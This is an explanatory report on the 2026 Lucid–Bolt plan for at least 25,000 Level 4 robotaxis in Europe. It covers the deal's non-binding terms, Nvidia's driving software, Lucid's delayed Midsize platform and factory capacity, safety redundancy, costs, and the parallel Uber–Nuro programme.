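# The Lucid and Bolt plan for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe

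## What Lucid and Bolt announced

On 17 September 2026 Lucid, an American maker of electric cars, and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced that they would develop a self-driving car together for European cities. Bolt aims to run at least 25,000 of the cars as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver. On 21 October Bolt added that the cars would use driving software from the American chip company Nvidia, and that a programme to collect driving data would start in Madrid in 2027.

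The planned number is very large for Europe, where robotaxis are still mostly in testing. *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the deal, said the robotaxi plan would be the biggest yet for the continent if carried out. In August 2026, Zagreb became the first European city to open fully driverless rides to the general public, according to *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026).

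California-based Lucid loses money on the cars it sells to private buyers, and its new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, is looking to robotaxis for more income. Lucid plans to build the cars for Bolt on its upcoming Midsize platform, a set of shared parts for smaller, cheaper models. It has delayed the first of these models to 2027.

Bolt was founded in 2013, according to PAVE Europe, a group that educates the public about self-driving vehicles and has Bolt as a member. Bolt's founder, Markus Villig, still runs the company. Its business has so far relied on human drivers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* that Bolt has more than 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers and couriers, in over 50 countries and 850 cities.

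### Level 4 and the terms around it

Lucid and Bolt want the car to reach Level 4 on the scale for automated driving created by SAE International, an engineering body. The scale runs from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. A Level 4 car drives itself without human help within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

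A Level 4 car might be designed and approved to drive itself only in central Madrid, at city speeds, in dry weather or rain. A trip from the Puerta del Sol to Atocha station lies entirely inside this operational design domain, so the passenger can sleep on the way. If the same passenger wants to go skiing, and the last stretch of road climbs through snow to a mountain pass, the operator has to turn the trip down or the car has to stop somewhere safe before the snow begins. The car can't hand control to the passenger, whereas a Level 3 car has a driver who may look away from the road but must take over on request.

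The label "Level 4" alone is not enough to judge how useful a car is. A shuttle that drives along one fenced lane at 20 km/h and a taxi that covers an entire city day and night can both be Level 4, but they have different operational design domains.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving, including the sensors, the computers, and the programs that turn sensor readings into steering and braking. An ADS-ready vehicle is a car with the wiring, sensor mounts, and backup brakes and steering that an ADS needs. It needs the backups because a robotaxi has no driver to step in. If the power assistance for the brakes fails in an ordinary car, for example, the driver can still push the pedal harder. An ADS-ready car can't operate as a robotaxi until someone installs a working ADS in it.

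### The announcement of 17 September

Lucid and Bolt committed to developing the ADS-ready vehicle together. They would start from the product stage so that Bolt's needs could shape the design, instead of converting a finished model, as is usual. Villig argued for this approach on the grounds that self-driving in Europe needs "data, software, vehicles, and operations to work as one system". The table lists who was to do what and how firmly the companies stated it at the announcement.

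| Task | Who | How firm on 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirements for vehicle, software, safety and rider experience | Bolt, through its unit Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions | Bolt "will" do it |
| Designing the ADS-ready vehicle | Lucid and Bolt together; on Lucid's side a new unit, Lucid Technologies | They "will" do it |
| Supplying the car | Lucid, on the Midsize platform | Planned; the platform is not yet on the market |
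| Design for computers and sensors | Nvidia, with its reference design Hyperion | "Expected" |
| Driving software | Nobody named | Bolt to bring in partners later |
| Fleet infrastructure, operating systems and partnerships with cities | Bolt | Bolt "will" do it |
| Owning and operating the fleet | Bolt | Bolt "intends" to |

Hyperion is a design for a self-driving car's computers and sensors. It does not specify the driving software, so the most difficult part of the ADS had no supplier in September. The closest statement on where Lucid would build the cars was Napoli's comment that the deal would help Lucid expand capacity at its new factory in Saudi Arabia, as 凤凰网 reported.

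The verbs in the table get weaker from the design work to the fleet itself, and they are weakest for the headline figure of 25,000 cars. In the companies' release, published by Lucid (2026), Bolt only "aims to deploy" at least that many. The Spanish version, in Europa Press' *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026), uses *tiene como objetivo desplegar* ("has the objective of deploying"), which has the same sense. A company listed on the US stock market has legal reasons to choose such words carefully, so it is fair to read them literally.

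Bolt and Lucid signed only a memorandum of understanding, 凤凰网 reported. Such a document records what the parties intend to do together, usually without binding either of them to buy or sell anything. Neither company disclosed financial terms or said when Bolt would begin ordering cars. *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain* (Holloway, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that there was no firm order yet.

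Napoli called the deal a very important step for Lucid financially, although no payment was disclosed. He attributed this to confidence, saying that moving fast on the project would make Lucid surer of its direction and reassure its board and investors. Lucid's shares rose 5.5% before the market opened, according to *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

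Napoli said that Lucid planned to bring out its first self-driving cars on its mass-market platform in 2028 at the earliest. He was probably referring to the Midsize car that Bolt is waiting for, rather than to all Lucid robotaxis, because the ride-hailing company Uber was due to start deploying Lucid vehicles in the United States in 2026. If so, Bolt would receive its first Lucid vehicle in 2028 at the earliest, but the companies have not said how quickly the rest would follow. Bolt's only dated fleet target is 100,000 self-driving vehicles from all makers by 2035, and it calls the Lucid cars "a major step" towards that goal.

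### The update of 21 October

In October Bolt announced that its Lucid cars will run the Alpamayo Stack, Nvidia's driving software, on top of Hyperion, Nvidia's computing design, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. Bolt and Nvidia will adapt the software to European driving. Every part of the planned robotaxi now has a named supplier, with Lucid providing the car and Nvidia the computing design and software.

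The choice ties Bolt more closely to Nvidia than to Lucid. Lucid is only the first carmaker whose vehicles Bolt plans to equip with Alpamayo, and Bolt has also been working since December 2025 with Stellantis, the group behind Peugeot, Fiat and Opel, on Level 4 vehicles for Europe. If Lucid's car came late or not at all, Bolt could in principle move its work with Nvidia to another company's car, though the system would have to be fitted and tested again. Lucid now has two robotaxi customers using different systems, since Uber's cars use software from the American company Nuro.

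A data-collection programme is due to begin in Madrid in 2027. The cars will carry no riders at first, but the programme still needs regulatory approval. Germany and France are the next key markets, with no dates given. Bolt did not say which Lucid model it would use in Madrid. If Napoli's 2028 date for the Midsize robotaxi holds, the programme will begin before the car it is meant to serve is available.

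### Intentions that look like commitments

On the evidence available in September, Bolt had agreed to develop a vehicle with Lucid and had stated how many it would like to run, but it had not ordered any. Some of the coverage made the plan sound firmer than this. Browning wrote that Bolt "has agreed to deploy" at least 25,000 vehicles and called the deal Bolt's largest commitment yet, which a quick reader could take to mean that Bolt had bought the cars.

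Reports describe Uber's arrangement with Lucid in stronger terms than Bolt's. Claims Journal reported that Uber "committed" to deploy at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles, while the same article says only that Bolt plans and intends to deploy its vehicles. Uber also invested $300 million when it first signed up for 20,000 cars in July 2025, according to Lambert. Nobody has reported an investment by Bolt in Lucid as part of the September deal. Adding Uber's 35,000 and Bolt's 25,000 to say that Lucid has 60,000 robotaxis on its books would treat Bolt's plan as a commitment.

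The October news settled which driving software the cars will run if Bolt buys them, but it did not turn the aim into an order. It makes the plan somewhat more credible, because Bolt and Nvidia now have engineering work to do on it together, and companies seldom take on such work for a project they expect to drop. But Bolt could do most of that work and still buy only 2,000 cars, or buy them from another maker.

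In Madrid, 2027 is the date for starting data collection with sensor-equipped Lucid cars, not for opening a taxi service. Bolt has given no date for when people there will be able to hail one. Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's president and head of autonomous driving, praised the Region of Madrid for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility", and readers could take "commercial" to mean that paid rides will begin in 2027. Kay Stepper, the president of Lucid Technologies, was more exact and called the start of data collection one of "the first steps".

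Lucid and Bolt have agreed on joint development of an ADS-ready car, a division of the work and the use of Nvidia's software. Bolt intends to own a fleet of at least 25,000 cars and to begin gathering data in Madrid in 2027. When they made their announcements, the companies had not yet settled the price of a car, the date of a first order or the first city with paying passengers.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
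|---|---|
| December 2025 | Bolt and Stellantis agree to work towards Level 4 vehicles in Europe, with trials planned from 2026 (Browning) |
| First half of 2026 | Bolt announces a partnership with Nvidia to use Hyperion |
| June 2026 | Bolt, Stellantis and the Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai announce a test programme in Luxembourg with a midsize van (Browning) |
| Early August 2026 | Lucid postpones the first Midsize model, the Cosmos, to 2027 |
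| 17 September 2026 | Lucid and Bolt announce their memorandum of understanding and the target of at least 25,000 cars |
| 21 October 2026 | Bolt chooses Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack and names Madrid, then Germany and France |
| 2027 (planned) | Data collection starts in Madrid, without riders at first and subject to approval |
| 2028 at the earliest (planned) | Lucid's first self-driving cars on the Midsize platform |
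| 2035 (goal) | 100,000 self-driving vehicles of all makes on Bolt's platform |

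## Why some expect the fleet and others doubt it

Investors took the September announcement better than journalists did. Lucid's shares rose on the news, though shareholders may not expect 25,000 robotaxis. Even a one-in-ten chance of the full fleet can justify paying more for a share than before the announcement. The stock-market coverage also had reservations. Holloway wrote that "gaps remain", and Insider Monkey titled its article *Lucid (LCID) Rises After Bolt Partnership, But Cash Burn Remains a Concern*.

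The technology and car press was cautious too. Holt (2026) summarized *Lucid and Bolt plan to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis across Europe* with the words "At least that's the hope." In France, Pujol (2026) ended the headline of *Ce partenariat promet 25 000 voitures autonomes en Europe* with *mais il y a un problème de taille* ("but there is a sizeable problem"). Caradisiac's *25 000 véhicules sans conducteur* (2026) was more mixed. Caradisiac asked in its summary whether the deal could make Europe a champion of self-driving transport, but the article's web address contains the words *pari fou* ("mad bet").

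Some Spanish coverage in October reported more than the companies had announced. According to the headline of El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026), Bolt would launch its service in Madrid in 2027, but Bolt had announced only data collection for that year.

### The companies' case

Four executives have argued for the project in public: Markus Villig and Jevgeni Kabanov at Bolt, and Silvio Napoli and Kay Stepper at Lucid. None of them has set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together roughly like this:

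1. Europe has very few robotaxis and needs ones that suit its own roads and laws.
2. The car, the software, the data and the daily running of the fleet depend on each other, so the companies responsible for them should design them together.
3. Lucid has electric-car technology that it can extend from private cars to robotaxis.
4. Bolt already has the riders.
5. Bolt and its partners are therefore well placed to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on European streets.

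Villig said in November that Europe is "way behind" on robotaxis, according to Euronews' *Will Bolt choose Europe or the US for its IPO?* (2026). This is partly good news for a company that wants to enter the market, because no rival has filled it yet. Bolt is also looking for places where foreign experience may be of limited use. *Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027* (Browning, 2026) reports that the company plans a pilot with Helsinki and the neighbouring cities of Espoo and Vantaa to develop a service for cities with harsh winters. The area under discussion includes the city centre, the route to the airport and some ring roads. The regional transport authority, a partner in the pilot, wants the cars to work with its buses and trains.

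The argument for designing everything together is that the software engineers and the fleet operator can ask for changes to the car before they become expensive. Suppose the engineers find that the roof cameras can't see a small child stepping out between parked cars in a narrow street, and they want another camera low on the front bumper. Adding one is a small change while the car is still a drawing, but an expensive one once the factory has its tools and the car has passed its crash tests. The fleet operator will also need to ask early for doors that close by themselves, because a robotaxi can't drive off if the last passenger left one open.

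Data collection is part of the same argument. Software trained on one arrangement of cameras often does worse with another, so recordings from Lucid cars in Madrid should be more useful for the Bolt fleet than recordings from other vehicles.

Napoli, speaking for Lucid, called shared self-driving transport "the perfect opportunity to extend our unique technology beyond consumer vehicles". Lambert reported that Stepper's new unit, Lucid Technologies, combines the company's work on AI, driver assistance and self-driving. This lets Bolt work with a single unit on most of the engineering.

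Bolt's strongest asset is probably its customers. Browning noted that they give it a large network for introducing driverless rides once the vehicles and approvals are in place. If each of the 25,000 cars made 20 trips a day, Bolt would have to sell half a million driverless trips daily. That is about 180 million a year, or slightly less than one for each of Bolt's more than 200 million customers, though not all of them live in Europe. Bolt can also send a human driver when a trip leaves the operational design domain, as the ski trip from Madrid does, whereas a company with only robotaxis would have to turn the customer down.

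Kabanov expects the fleet to grow "city by city, on European terms". Browning (2026) reported in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* that Bolt has five vehicles on public roads in two Luxembourg communes. They use Pony.ai's driving system, carry a safety operator and do not yet take passengers. To reach Bolt's target of 100,000 by the end of 2035, the number on its platform would have to triple every year for nine years. That would mean adding only 40 vehicles in the first two years and about 65,000 in the last year.

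### The sceptics' case

The published doubts come mainly from journalists who cover cars and shares. One of their complaints is that the companies risked little by announcing such a large number. Bolt has not ordered any cars, so it can probably drop the plan without losing much. The announcement also brought both companies publicity and raised Lucid's share price. The number is therefore better evidence of what the companies would like than of what they will do.

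The car is also late, as Lambert pointed out on the day of the announcement, and Lucid's history makes the delay more worrying. The company has repeatedly missed targets and pushed back dates since it went public, according to evmagazine.eu's *Lucid Motors Scraps Its 2026 Production Target*. The article also warned European buyers that well-engineered cars have often come from brands that later disappeared, leaving owners with hardware that nobody supported. If that happened to Lucid, Bolt could have thousands of cars without spare parts or software updates.

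Lucid's cash burn therefore matters to Bolt as well as to shareholders. Lucid spends more than it takes in and has to get the difference from investors or lenders. If they stop funding it before the Midsize cars are in production, Bolt will have no manufacturer for its robotaxi.

The software is another reason for doubt. In October, Nvidia presented European projects that build on Hyperion, including those of Bolt and Lucid, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars and the freight company Einride. Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of them was running as a full commercial service on public roads and that most still needed regulatory approval. Bolt's five vehicles in Luxembourg provide little evidence about the software Bolt has chosen for the Lucid cars, because they run Pony.ai's system.

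These doubts compound because the fleet depends on several things going right at once, so someone can be fairly hopeful about each one and still doubt the whole plan. If, for illustration, the car, the software, the approvals and the money each had an independent 70% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

The companies could reply that the four do affect each other. For example, an approved car that drives well would make it much easier to raise money. The sceptics conclude that people should treat the 25,000 as a hope rather than a forecast until Bolt orders cars and Lucid builds them.

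### The road-safety case

Road-safety groups are mainly concerned with what evidence authorities should demand before automated driving spreads. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, has raised this issue repeatedly in 2026 over Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The system can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

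In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), published in April, ETSC objects to both the scale of the decision and how the European Union makes it. EU approval would allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe on the basis of a single country's approval. The committee that decides is unelected and meets behind closed doors.

In June the organisation wrote to EU transport ministers about the system and argued that a crash in the United States had highlighted a gap in European oversight. ETSC had warned in April that the decision could come within weeks, but member states had still not voted by the start of December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

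All of this concerns cars with a driver, so it isn't opposition to Bolt's fleet. A well-known danger of supervised driving is that people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. Robotaxis don't have this problem because their passengers never have to watch the road.

The demand for evidence does carry over to driverless cars, and there are reasons to think it should be stricter for them:

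- A robotaxi has nobody on board to correct a mistake.
- Every car in the fleet runs much the same software. When a human driver has a bad habit, it affects one car, but a fault in the software could affect all 25,000.
- The companies that sell and run the cars also collect most of the data on how safely they drive.

If these premises are right, independent experts should examine the data before the fleet grows from dozens of cars to thousands, even if this disrupts the companies' schedule.

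Nvidia and its partners accept that regulators will want proof. Potter reports that they are using a product called Halos Safe to turn test and fleet data into safety evidence that regulators can trace to its source. How well this satisfies people who want independent evidence will depend largely on whether outsiders can check the data.

### Where the three views meet

All of these arguments are consistent with Level 4 taxis existing and Europe opening to them. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Europe had no commercial robotaxi service and gave money, infrastructure and regulation as the reasons. Tal Brener, a former finance chief in the ride-hailing business, considered money the biggest of the three. Seventeen months later, people in Zagreb were taking driverless rides. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is testing in Munich and plans to open in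 Germany in late 2027. Claims Journal described the industry as moving from pilots to commercial service, "especially in Europe".

Bolt and Lucid also agree with their critics that they need official approval to start, and they have said they will work with European regulators and policymakers.

### The questions on which they part

The companies and the sceptics disagree about whether Lucid can build the car and stay funded. The companies cite Lucid's technology and a design process that accounts for Bolt's needs from the start, while the sceptics cite the delays and the cash burn. Lucid would also have to survive well beyond the first delivery, since a fleet needs parts and updates for as long as it runs.

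Another question is whether Nvidia's software can drive in European cities with nobody ready to take over. Bolt and Nvidia expect to do this by adapting the software and testing it on local data. The sceptics want to see it in commercial service first. People concerned with road safety would also ask who decides that the software is good enough, and on what evidence.

It is not clear that the law will allow so many robotaxis, even if they drive well. European Union rules limit one route to approval to 1,500 cars of a type per year, and national authorities have their own permits. A company aiming for 25,000 would need such limits to loosen or another route to approval. People who want independent evidence first may welcome a limit that keeps early fleets small.

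It is also unclear whether Bolt can pay for the cars and keep them busy. Lucid has said that its Midsize models will cost less than $50,000, according to evmagazine.eu, so 25,000 of them would cost up to $1.25 billion before adding the self-driving equipment. Bolt could raise the money by listing its shares, and Euronews has asked where it might do so. When a human driver on Bolt's platform has no passengers, Bolt loses its share of the fare, but the driver bears most of the cost of the car. Bolt would bear all of that cost for any robotaxi it owned.

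## The car and when Lucid can build it

Bolt's robotaxi depends on a family of cars that Lucid has built as prototypes but not yet put on sale. At an investor day in March 2026, Lucid (2026) announced three models for private buyers on its Midsize platform. Two are SUVs, the Cosmos and the Earth, with the Earth aimed at buyers with "an even more adventurous spirit". Lucid has yet to present the third. It also showed the Lunar, a concept for a two-seat robotaxi on the same platform.

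The September announcement named the platform but no model, so the Bolt car could resemble any of these. The choice would matter to passengers, since a family of three couldn't ride together in a Lunar. Carscoops (2026) calls the Cosmos essentially Lucid's version of the Rivian R2, an American electric SUV about 4.7 metres long. At a similar length, the Cosmos would be shorter than the Gravity, Lucid's current SUV, and easier to manoeuvre in narrow European streets.

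To keep the US starting price below $50,000, Lucid relies mainly on a small battery, because batteries make up about 30–40% of the cost of an electric car. Lucid says the Cosmos needs only 69 kWh to travel 300 miles (about 480 km). According to Electrek, Lucid claims that the battery cells for the same range would cost Chinese carmakers $2,000 more, German ones $1,500 more and American ones $500 more.

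The range, efficiency and charging figures are Lucid's internal estimates, and none are certified, according to Potter in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser*. InsideEVs (2026) corrected a story that credited the Cosmos with more than 300 miles of range, because Lucid had disclosed only the battery size needed to go that far.

### Efficiency and price in a taxi

Lucid projects a best efficiency of 4.5 miles per kWh for the Cosmos, or about 13.8 kWh per 100 km. Electrek gives 3.4 miles per kWh for the Hyundai Ioniq 5, a popular electric SUV, or about 18.3 kWh per 100 km. The further a car drives, the more money this difference saves. If electricity costs €0.30 per kWh, a private owner who drives 12,000 km a year would save about €160 a year with the Cosmos compared with the Ioniq 5. If each robotaxi covers 80,000 km a year, Bolt would save about €1,100 per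 car annually, or €27 million across 25,000 cars.

Bolt's robotaxis would probably use more electricity than these figures imply, because the figures are for a private car with a smooth roof. A robotaxi's protruding sensors add drag, and its computers draw power whenever it drives. If the computers and sensors drew 1 kW in traffic averaging 20 km/h, they would add 5 kWh per 100 km, more than the entire saving. Other electric robotaxis carry a similar load, so Lucid's could still use less electricity than they do.

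Charging speed also matters more in a taxi. Most private cars can charge overnight, but a taxi that has to charge during the evening rush loses fares. Lucid expects the Cosmos to add 200 miles (about 320 km) in 14 minutes. The robotaxi in the example drives about 220 km a day, so one short stop a day might be enough.

Private buyers often pay extra for features that earn a taxi operator nothing. The all-wheel-drive Cosmos should reach 60 mph in 3.5 seconds, according to EVKX's *Lucid Cosmos*, but few passengers would pay a higher fare for that. Every extra $5,000 per car would add $125 million to Bolt's cost for 25,000 cars. Bolt would also have to replace its cars sooner than a private owner does, since a car driven 80,000 km a year reaches 400,000 km in five years.

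### Making the car ADS-ready

Marc Winterhoff, then Lucid's interim chief executive, said in October 2025 that the Midsize design could already accommodate self-driving technology, as reported in Transport Topics' *Lucid Partners With Nvidia on Self-Driving Cars*. In its annual report to the US markets regulator, Lucid's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company credits the Gravity with "redundant electrical and controls architectures". "Redundant" here means that a second part can take over when the first one fails. Neither statement lists the parts, but a car that drives without a human generally needs the following:

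- Two ways to brake. In many modern cars an electronic controller reads the pedal and runs an electric motor that puts the brake fluid under pressure. A robotaxi needs a second unit that can build up the pressure on its own.
- Two ways to steer. The steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own controller, so that either set can still turn the wheels.
- Two power supplies. Each has its own battery and wiring, and a switch separates them if one short-circuits.
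- Firm mounts for the sensors. If a camera turns by just one degree, the system will misjudge the position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost a metre.
- Sensor cleaning. Water nozzles or air jets have to remove mud and insects, because nobody on board will do it.
- A computer that can fail safely. If the main computer crashes, a second one must be able to steer the car and bring it to a stop.

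Suppose the main brake controller fails while the car is driving through a city at 50 km/h. The controller normally sends a signal many times a second to show that it is working. When several signals in a row fail to arrive, the backup unit takes over the brakes. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time.

The car's next step depends on the traffic. If the road ahead is clear, the driving computer turns on the hazard lights and slows the car gently. At 2 m/s², the car needs about seven seconds and 48 metres to stop, and it can use that time to pull over. The parking brake then holds it in place, and the operator sends another car for the passenger. The first car should not finish the trip on the backup, because nothing would take over if the backup failed too.

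The failure is much more dangerous if it happens just as a child runs into the road. Suppose the main brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s² and the backup only at 5 m/s². The car would stop in 12 metres with the main brakes, but with the backup it would need 19 metres, plus the 2.8 metres it covers during the switch, or about 22 in all. The engineers therefore have to decide how strong to make the backup, and a stronger one usually costs more.

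The two brake units also mustn't share a weakness, such as a fuse that would disable both if it blew. Separate wiring is hard to add later because it runs through the whole car. Auto Connected Car News' *The Next Chapter of Lucid Motors Smart Ranging* (2026) argues that Lucid saves a lot of money by building cars ready for Level 4 at the factory, whereas re-engineering an existing platform can cost competitors billions and add years.

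That argument is convincing for brakes, steering and wiring, but it doesn't settle who pays for the backups. If every Cosmos has them, private buyers pay for parts most of them don't need, which makes it harder to keep the price below $50,000. If only the robotaxis have them, Lucid has to build a second version of the car and spread its development cost over far fewer vehicles.

### The delay

In February 2026 Lucid still planned to start Midsize production late that year. Napoli announced the delay on 4 August, during his first earnings call as chief executive. Carscoops noted that the press release about the results didn't mention it.

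Napoli gave two main reasons for the delay. He wanted to "launch the car when it is ready with top quality", according to Jalopnik's *Lucid's Cosmos Delayed Until Next Year*, and the Saudi factory that will build the Cosmos was not ready. Lucid said in its results the same day (*Form 8-K*, 2026) that it was still installing the machines for stamping, body, paint and final assembly to prepare for production trials. The Cosmos will be the first car the factory builds from start to finish. Until now, workers there have only reassembled kits of cars made in Arizona.

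The August reports differ on the new date. Carscoops wrote that the factory would not be ready to build the Cosmos until the second half of 2027. InsideEVs reported that production would begin in early 2027 and increase in the second half. Potter reported that on the next earnings call, in November, Napoli said production was "due in the second half of 2027". Either the start slipped again by a few months, or Napoli meant volume production.

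Lucid says that in the first quarter of 2027 it will announce dates for the car's unveiling and production. In November it said pilot production had entered its final phase, which is a better sign than anything it reported in August. But the production date still depends partly on suppliers, which Jalopnik says Lucid needs to have near the factory. Lucid has funding into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026), so a further delay of a few months could outlast it.

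The first robotaxis will arrive later than the first Cosmos cars. Before the delay, Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, expected a "relatively slow ramp" in 2027 and a move towards fuller capacity in 2028, according to Particle News. If the factory follows the same pattern but starts six to twelve months later, it will still be increasing output for much of 2028. Lucid's first self-driving cars on the platform would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, so Bolt would probably receive only small numbers at first.

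The delay also affects the data collection in Madrid. As Lambert pointed out, Bolt has not named the Lucid model it will use there. If the programme begins early in 2027, the Gravity is the obvious candidate because Lucid already builds it. But Bolt and Nvidia would then have to repeat some of the work for the Midsize car, because its cameras are in different positions.

### How many cars Lucid can build

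Lucid has far more production capacity than it uses. Its Arizona factory can build 90,000 cars a year. Its Saudi factory can assemble 5,000 a year from kits, and Lucid is adding capacity for 150,000 complete cars. Lucid delivered only 15,841 cars in 2025 (Lucid, 2026). TradeArabia's *Lucid delivers over 15,000 vehicles in 2025, up 55%* reported that production that year was in line with the company's guidance of about 18,000.

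In February, Lucid planned to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars in 2026. It then built 4,774 in the second quarter and 2,954 in the third. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to Lucid's decision to cut one of its two Arizona shifts in June while it sold cars it had already built. At the third-quarter rate, Lucid would build about 12,000 cars a year, or 13% of the Arizona factory's capacity.

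Bolt has not published a delivery schedule, so this report uses two hypothetical ones to give a rough idea of the numbers. In the slow schedule, Lucid delivers the 25,000 cars evenly over the eight years from 2028 to 2035, the target year for Bolt's wider fleet goal. In the fast schedule, Lucid delivers them from 2029 to 2031.

The table shows the number of cars per year while Lucid is supplying both fleets. Uber originally planned to deploy 20,000 Lucid cars over six years. The table assumes that Uber will also take six years to deploy its current total of at least 35,000, and that private buyers will buy as many cars each year as they did in 2025.

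| Customer | Slow schedule | Fast schedule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bolt | 3,125 | 8,333 |
| Uber | 5,833 | 5,833 |
| Private buyers | 15,841 | 15,841 |
| Total | 24,799 | 30,007 |

Lucid would have to build cars at two to two and a half times its third-quarter rate, though the total on the slow schedule is slightly less than it had planned to build in 2026 alone. The new part of the Saudi factory could build Bolt's entire fleet in two months at full capacity. It could supply both Bolt and Uber on the fast schedule while running at a tenth of capacity.

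But assuming evenly spread deliveries is generous, because robotaxi fleets tend to start small while the operator tests the service, and then grow faster. If Lucid's cars remained a quarter of a Bolt fleet that tripled every year until 2035, Lucid would have to deliver almost 17,000 cars in the last year. The Saudi factory could still build that many if it worked as planned.

Lucid's difficulty is therefore getting the new factory to work and selling enough cars to keep it busy. Moving production of the Cosmos to Arizona would not be an easy solution. Napoli said the factory there was designed for the Air saloon and the Gravity, and that adding a line for the Midsize cars would "create inefficiencies", according to Jalopnik.

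Robotaxis alone can't fill the Saudi factory. On the fast schedule, Bolt and Uber would together take about 14,000 cars a year, so most of the remaining capacity would have to go to private buyers. If few people want a Cosmos, the factory's costs will be spread over fewer cars, and Lucid may struggle to offer Bolt a low price. If the Cosmos sells well, Bolt may have to compete with private buyers for the first cars. In a shortage, Uber would probably get cars before Bolt because its deal is firmer.

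### Import duties

Import duties would affect the price but probably wouldn't decide whether the fleet gets built. The European Union's standard duty on imported cars is 10%, which would apply to cars from the Saudi factory unless the EU and Saudi Arabia agreed on a lower rate. On a car with a customs value of $50,000, the duty would be $5,000, or $125 million for 25,000 cars.

Cars from Arizona might be cheaper to import, since the EU pledged in 2025 to remove its duties on American industrial goods, including cars. This would help if Bolt used Gravitys in Madrid, but the Midsize cars are due to come from Saudi Arabia. The companies could reduce the duty somewhat by fitting the expensive self-driving computers and sensors after the cars reach Europe, so that the car duty would not apply to that equipment.

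A $5,000 duty spread over 400,000 km adds little more than one cent per kilometre. In the earlier example, the Cosmos would save about the same amount on electricity over five years compared with the Ioniq 5.

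## Lucid as a supplier of robotaxis

Taxi fleets are an unusual market for a luxury carmaker like Lucid, which is looking to them mainly because it has too few private buyers. Lucid delivered 3,806 cars between July and September 2026, Dnistran reported.

A fleet order could lower the cost of every car Lucid builds, because a factory costs much the same to run whether it is busy or half empty. Suppose, for illustration, that the Arizona factory has fixed costs of $600 million a year. At the present rate of about 12,000 cars a year, that is $50,000 per car. If a fleet customer bought another 6,000 cars a year, roughly the annual average for Uber's order, the fixed cost would fall to about $33,000 per car.

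Fleet orders can also be steadier than private demand, which dropped suddenly in the United States after the federal tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025. And a fleet customer may help pay for development. Uber has agreed to invest $500 million in Lucid, and Nuro is developing the driving software for Uber's cars, so Lucid doesn't have to develop it.

The main drawback for Lucid is the price it can charge. A company ordering thousands of identical cars can bargain much harder than a family buying one, and it will skip the expensive options that earn luxury carmakers much of their profit. If Lucid sells each robotaxi for less than the cost of its parts and labour, a larger order will increase the total loss.

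Lucid would also depend on very few buyers, and they may take delivery more slowly than press reports suggest. In 2022 the Saudi government agreed to buy at least 50,000 Lucid cars over ten years, with an option on 50,000 more. From 2022 to 2025, Lucid delivered about 36,000 cars to all its customers.

### The deal with Uber and Nuro

Nuro is a Californian company that two former Google engineers founded in 2016. It began with small delivery robots and now licenses its driving system. In July 2025 Uber, Nuro and Lucid agreed that Lucid would build the cars, Nuro would supply the ADS, and Uber or its fleet partners would own the cars and offer rides through Uber's app. Uber planned to deploy at least 20,000 Gravity SUVs over six years and invested $300 million in Lucid.

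The companies enlarged the deal on 14 April 2026. Lucid (2026) announced that Uber would now take at least 35,000 vehicles, including Midsize models, and invest another $200 million. WardsAuto reported that Lucid confirmed Napoli as chief executive the same day.

Uber's $200 million was less than a fifth of the $1.05 billion that Lucid raised that day. The largest part, $550 million, came from Ayar Third Investment Company, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Ayar bought convertible preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares and can later be exchanged for them. Lucid raised the remaining $300 million by selling ordinary shares to the public.

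Nuro began testing the Gravity on public roads in December 2025. Faisal (2026) reported in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area* that Nuro drove it around the clock in Houston and the San Francisco Bay Area, always with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Lucid finished delivering the test vehicles in February, according to Zacks (2026). In May the California Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro a permit to test the Gravity without a driver, a type of permit that only six companies hold.

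Before removing the operator, Nuro ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas. There it could stage situations too dangerous for a public street, such as pedestrians in the car's path and other drivers ignoring its right of way. It also tested the system in large-scale simulation.

On 24 November 2026 the partners announced driverless testing on public roads. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) described the cars as almost ready to carry the public. The headline places the tests in San Francisco, but Faisal lists Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, smaller cities to the south. Their streets are generally wider and quieter than San Francisco's, so the tests are an easier start than the headline implies.

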